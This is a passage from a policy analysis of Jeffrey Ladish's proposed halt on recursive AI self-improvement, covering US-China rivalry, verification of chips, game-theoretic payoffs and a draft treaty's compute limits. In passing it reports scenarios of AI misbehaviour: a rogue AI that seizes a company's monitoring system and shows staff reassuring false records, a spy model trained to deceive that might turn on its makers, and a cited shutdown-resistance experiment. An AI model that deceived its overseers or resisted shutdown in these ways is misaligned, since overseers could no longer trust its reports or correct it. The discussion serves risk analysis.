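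Ladish replies that the halt is meant to let researchers finish difficult but probably achievable work. Mowshowitz has a better reply. He argues that nobody can prove a superintelligence is safe, but society doesn't demand proof of other technologies either. It reduces the risk to an acceptable level, weighing that against what it loses by waiting. A halt could end on those terms, but somebody would still have to decide what is acceptable. The objection has real force until Ladish names a test or a body to apply it. Governments could partly address it with an agreement that lapsed unless they renewed it, though Ladish has not proposed this.

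A long halt would also need stricter policing. The price of computation has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945, so more and more groups could afford to train dangerous systems. Ball and others fear that an effective ban would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Mowshowitz passes on the reply that countries already ban unsafe technologies without such an organisation. That is convincing for a five-year halt, while the most advanced research still needs enormous data centres, but much less so for a fifty-year halt.

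### A halt would delay the benefits

The halt Ladish wants would let companies go on making products and using AI to develop medicines. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, drafted a treaty on the same principle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe AI applications.

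This protects the benefits of existing AI but doesn't replace the discoveries a more capable system would have made. If cures for major diseases depend on such systems, people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. Ladish's version would delay fewer discoveries than the draft treaty, because human researchers could still improve their models, but it would still delay some.

The best reply is to concede that a delay of five or ten years would postpone the benefits, and to compare that with a permanent loss of control, which could forfeit them. The delay should seem worthwhile to someone who shares Ladish's view of AI motives, but not to someone who thinks the danger is very small. So the disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk, and the medical benefits do little to settle it.

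### Progress could be abrupt afterwards

The third objection is that a pause would create what AI researchers call an overhang. Chip factories would keep working during the pause, so developers could suddenly use all the accumulated compute when it ended. If the historical price trend continued, a fixed budget would buy roughly three to six times as much computation after five years, and ten to thirty-two times as much after ten. Capabilities might then jump faster than anyone could respond. Governments that foresaw the jump might be afraid to lift the pause, which would strengthen the first objection.

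At the end of the interview, Labenz mentioned overhang to Ladish, among other ideas, and suggested that it might even be better to put small models on all the world's computers early, so that the space would already be occupied if rogue systems arrived. Ladish did not answer either point directly.

The objection applies less to Ladish's halt than to the 2023 pause. Companies could still train models by ordinary means and would use new chips as they arrived, so there would be less unused capacity. But the models would keep getting better at AI research while companies were barred from letting them take it over. Once governments lifted the restriction, recursive self-improvement would begin with stronger models and more compute than if it began today.

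A supporter of the halt could reply that fast progress is dangerous mainly while people don't understand what motivates the systems, and that Ladish's condition would keep the halt in place until they do. A supporter could also reply that governments could lift the halt in stages, letting AI systems take over one part of the research at a time and checking the results before allowing the next. Neither reply is Ladish's, and the first depends on a reliable test of whether people understand enough.

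## Could the United States and China agree to stop?

Chinese companies could carry on if only American companies stopped. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimated in November 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The research that Ladish wants time for could take years, so a halt that long would need China's agreement.

### The case for racing

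Race framing is the view that AI is a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. People can hold this view and still agree with Ladish about how powerful superintelligence would be. The first country to have superintelligence could out-plan and out-hack all the others, perhaps permanently. If China would build it regardless of what the United States did, Americans could choose only whether a democracy or a one-party state controlled it.

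Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that an agreement would favour China. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China is behind in chips and in the most capable models, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They expect that American companies would obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud access, and to develop AI "as quickly as possible".

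The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Dodge and Hochberg cite Palisade's shutdown experiment and conclude that AI weapons are developing "a mind of their own", which goes further than Ladish does. But they never count this as a risk of going faster. If speed makes loss of control more likely, the winner of the race might not be able to control the AI it builds.

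### Ladish's answer

Ladish accepts that the competitive pressure is real. Anthropic fears that if it holds back, OpenAI won't, and the US and Chinese governments are in much the same position. But Ladish sees this as a coordination problem, in which everyone would be better off holding back together but nobody wants to go first, and says "let's solve the coordination problem". Ladish thinks the two countries could agree to avoid AI that might escape human control because "neither of us want that".

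In Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI development should always be "under human control", The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Donald Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

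Ladish is probably right that neither government wants to lose control, but that doesn't mean either thinks the danger is large enough to justify giving up an advantage. The military agreement is also about who orders an attack, so a country could comply with it fully while its AI systems designed their own successors.

### How rivalry makes the problem harder

Ladish gave The Cognitive Revolution two further reasons to worry about rivalry. The first is paranoia. If one country's AI could hack the other undetected, each government would wonder whether the other had made a breakthrough and was already inside its systems. Ladish said even security professionals find such suspicion nerve-racking, because they often cannot tell whether an intruder is there.

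This fear of undetected hacking could push governments towards a deal, because they would have more reason to want limits on AI, or away from one, because they couldn't be as sure of their own instruments. Ladish also described a rogue AI that took over a company's monitoring system and showed the staff only reassuring records. A hostile state could try to do the same to the equipment used to verify a treaty.

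Ladish's second warning is about alignment. He imagined a version of Claude built to spy and carry out sabotage, unsupervised, on the servers of Chinese technology companies, and called aligning it "extreme hard mode". Its makers would have to train it to deceive one group of people skilfully but never to deceive the makers themselves. Intelligence services ask the same of human spies, and some become double agents, even though people understand human minds fairly well.

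Ladish offered no experimental evidence for this. Most human spies stay loyal, and a model might also learn to tell friends from enemies. But developers already use inoculation prompting because cheating learned in training can spread. Training a model to lie to adversaries would carry the same risk, and the habit that spread would be more dangerous.

### How an agreement would work

Ladish expects advanced chips in data centres to run most of the intelligence on Earth, so anyone who wants to control AI must control the chips. Under Ladish's plan, the United States and China would first find out where each other's chips are, then roughly what each was using them for, such as serving customers or training a new model. Scientists would have to make this monitoring "fairly trustless", so that neither side had to take the other's word. The governments could then negotiate limits.

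Some of this would be useful without a treaty. Ladish wants cloud companies to know who is running what on their machines, which would help them catch human hackers as well as rogue AI.

Ladish did not explain why either country would disclose its chips before knowing what it would get in return. A rival could use a map of a country's data centres to choose targets. Governments might address this problem by trading small disclosures for small concessions, and Scher and colleagues propose building up their agreement in stages.

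Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not Ladish's proposal, but it shows how detailed the terms would have to be. It measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- Above 10^24 operations (a trillion trillion), training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they could train freely.

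Under the draft, nobody could keep more than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into them. The draft would also ban some research on better algorithms.

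The draft is much stricter than what Ladish asked for. He would let people keep training models by ordinary means. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. The draft also has to cover the whole world, because Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

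### Why verification matters

This example is the report's own. Suppose each government values winning the race and keeping control of its AI at 100, a joint halt at 60, losing to a rival that keeps control at 20, and catastrophe at 0. Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, whether one country races or both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win, so the result is worth an average of (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 to each.

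| What one side does | What the rival does | Value to that side | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Halts | 100 × (1 − p) | 80 | 50 |
| Races | Races | 60 × (1 − p) | 48 | 30 |
| Halts | Races | 20 × (1 − p) | 16 | 10 |

At p = 0.2, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A country that races gets 80 instead of 60 if its rival halts, and 48 instead of 16 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 48 each, although each would get 60 if both halted.

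At p = 0.5, a government should halt if it is sure its rival will halt, because 60 is more than 50, and race if it expects the rival to race, because 30 is more than 10. If it thinks the rival will halt with probability q, halting is worth 60q + 10(1 − q) and racing is worth 50q + 30(1 − q), so halting is better only if q is above two-thirds. Two governments that both put the chance of catastrophe at 50% would still race if each was only 60% sure the other would halt. Verification could make them confident enough to halt.

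A government begins to prefer halting alongside its rival at p = 0.4, where racing alone is also worth 60. Many published estimates of the risk from AI are lower. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, and Yoshua Bengio's 20%. These estimates aren't specific to racing, but they suggest that fear alone might not be enough to stop two governments.

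Verification could help even at p = 0.2, if each side promised to resume racing when it caught the other cheating. A side that cheated undetected would get 80, while one caught immediately would get 48. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 80 − 32d on average, which is less than 60 when d is above 62.5%. This assumes that the cheating side gains no head start before it is caught, so inspectors would need to detect cheating quickly.

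The conclusion depends on the chosen values. A government that valued a joint halt at just 40 would prefer it to racing alone only if p exceeded 0.6.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. The German case supports only part of their argument because, by their own account, other countries knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Better monitoring would not have fixed that, and a treaty on AI would likewise need a penalty that governments were prepared to use.

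Ladish's plan doesn't rely on China being trustworthy. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Restraint makes sense for each side only if that side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, as in the example at p = 0.5.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that meaningful verification is close to impossible. The same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design proteins, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no difference between these uses. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. The argument is a good objection to a treaty on how people use finished models, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips.

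The halt Ladish wants, to recursive self-improvement, is closer to the harder case. From outside, AI systems taking over a company's research might look much like its ordinary work. Inspectors would have to see whether people or AI systems were directing the research, not just know "roughly" what the chips were doing. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 goes some way towards this because, according to Lawfare, it envisions the two countries being extremely open about AI research. But that would mean showing a rival an AI company's most valuable secrets. The draft treaty's cruder limit would stop more useful work than Ladish's, but inspectors could check it more easily.

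### Hidden chips and better algorithms

People already evade chip controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over an alleged scheme to mislead Dell and Supermicro about where AI servers were going. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

These cases show that chips get past American export rules, but those rules operate without inspectors in Chinese data centres. The cases are also a problem for Dodge and Hochberg, whose own policy requires the United States to control physical chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". If nobody can track chips, that policy fails too. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that imperfect export controls still slow China down, while a treaty that China evaded might leave the United States as the only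 country that had stopped.

A cheat could break the draft treaty without a huge site. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At half that speed, the sixteen chips that anyone could keep would take about four years to reach the amount of computation the treaty bans, but 1,600 would take about two weeks. The 1,600 chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, a small sum for a government. Overtaking the leading companies would take far more chips and a power supply that is harder to hide.

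New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them, but that advantage may shrink if China makes more of its own. Inspectors could not track Chinese-made chips from the factory unless China let them in. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, although he thought it was "probably many years behind".

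Better algorithms could weaken an agreement even if inspectors found every chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the models people can train with a given amount of computation improve rapidly. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had once taken 32 times as much computation. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, but a researcher with a good idea is much harder to find than a data centre. Ladish's halt is more exposed to this problem because human researchers could keep improving their methods.

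### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The race framing assumes that China is trying to win the same race. In the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, an expert on China and AI describes the Chinese approach as "quite different" from the American one, which focuses on general intelligence and something close to superintelligence. A small difference in wording also suggests that the two countries have different aims. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement of the same talks by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence throughout.

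Neither is strong evidence about what China's government or companies are doing. If China really is less interested in superintelligence, it would give up less by halting and might sign an agreement more readily. But its priorities could change quickly if its leaders thought the United States was about to succeed, and the United States would need some way to notice. China's lack of interest today would therefore make verification more attractive, but verification would still be necessary.

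### Technology or politics?

Ladish called the monitoring "technically quite feasible" and said that the biggest difficulty was the politics and the messaging. But Ladish also said that it would take the best scientists to work out how to monitor chips with little trust, so the method isn't finished. Finding large data centres and putting inspectors in them looks feasible with present tools. Checking the chips remotely requires devices that engineers still have to develop, and nobody has shown how to verify a ban on recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues believe that their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could undermine it. Ladish's claim is therefore reasonable for a limit on large training runs, but too optimistic for the halt Ladish described.

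The claim about politics has held up better. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026).

Later that month the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, although the White House did not define an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said that analysts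 valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The channel might one day carry a warning about a rogue AI, but it does not show either country where the other's chips are, and finding that out is the first step in Ladish's plan.

The United States and China could both want to avoid losing control of AI and still fail to agree on who would be ahead when development stopped, a problem that Ladish's short answer leaves out. The timing of new US chip limits illustrates this. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries, in November, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions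 to get a mutual one. But Bessent insists that American companies keep their lead.

On 6 December Amodei said that the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where their main unfinished business appeared to be tariffs.
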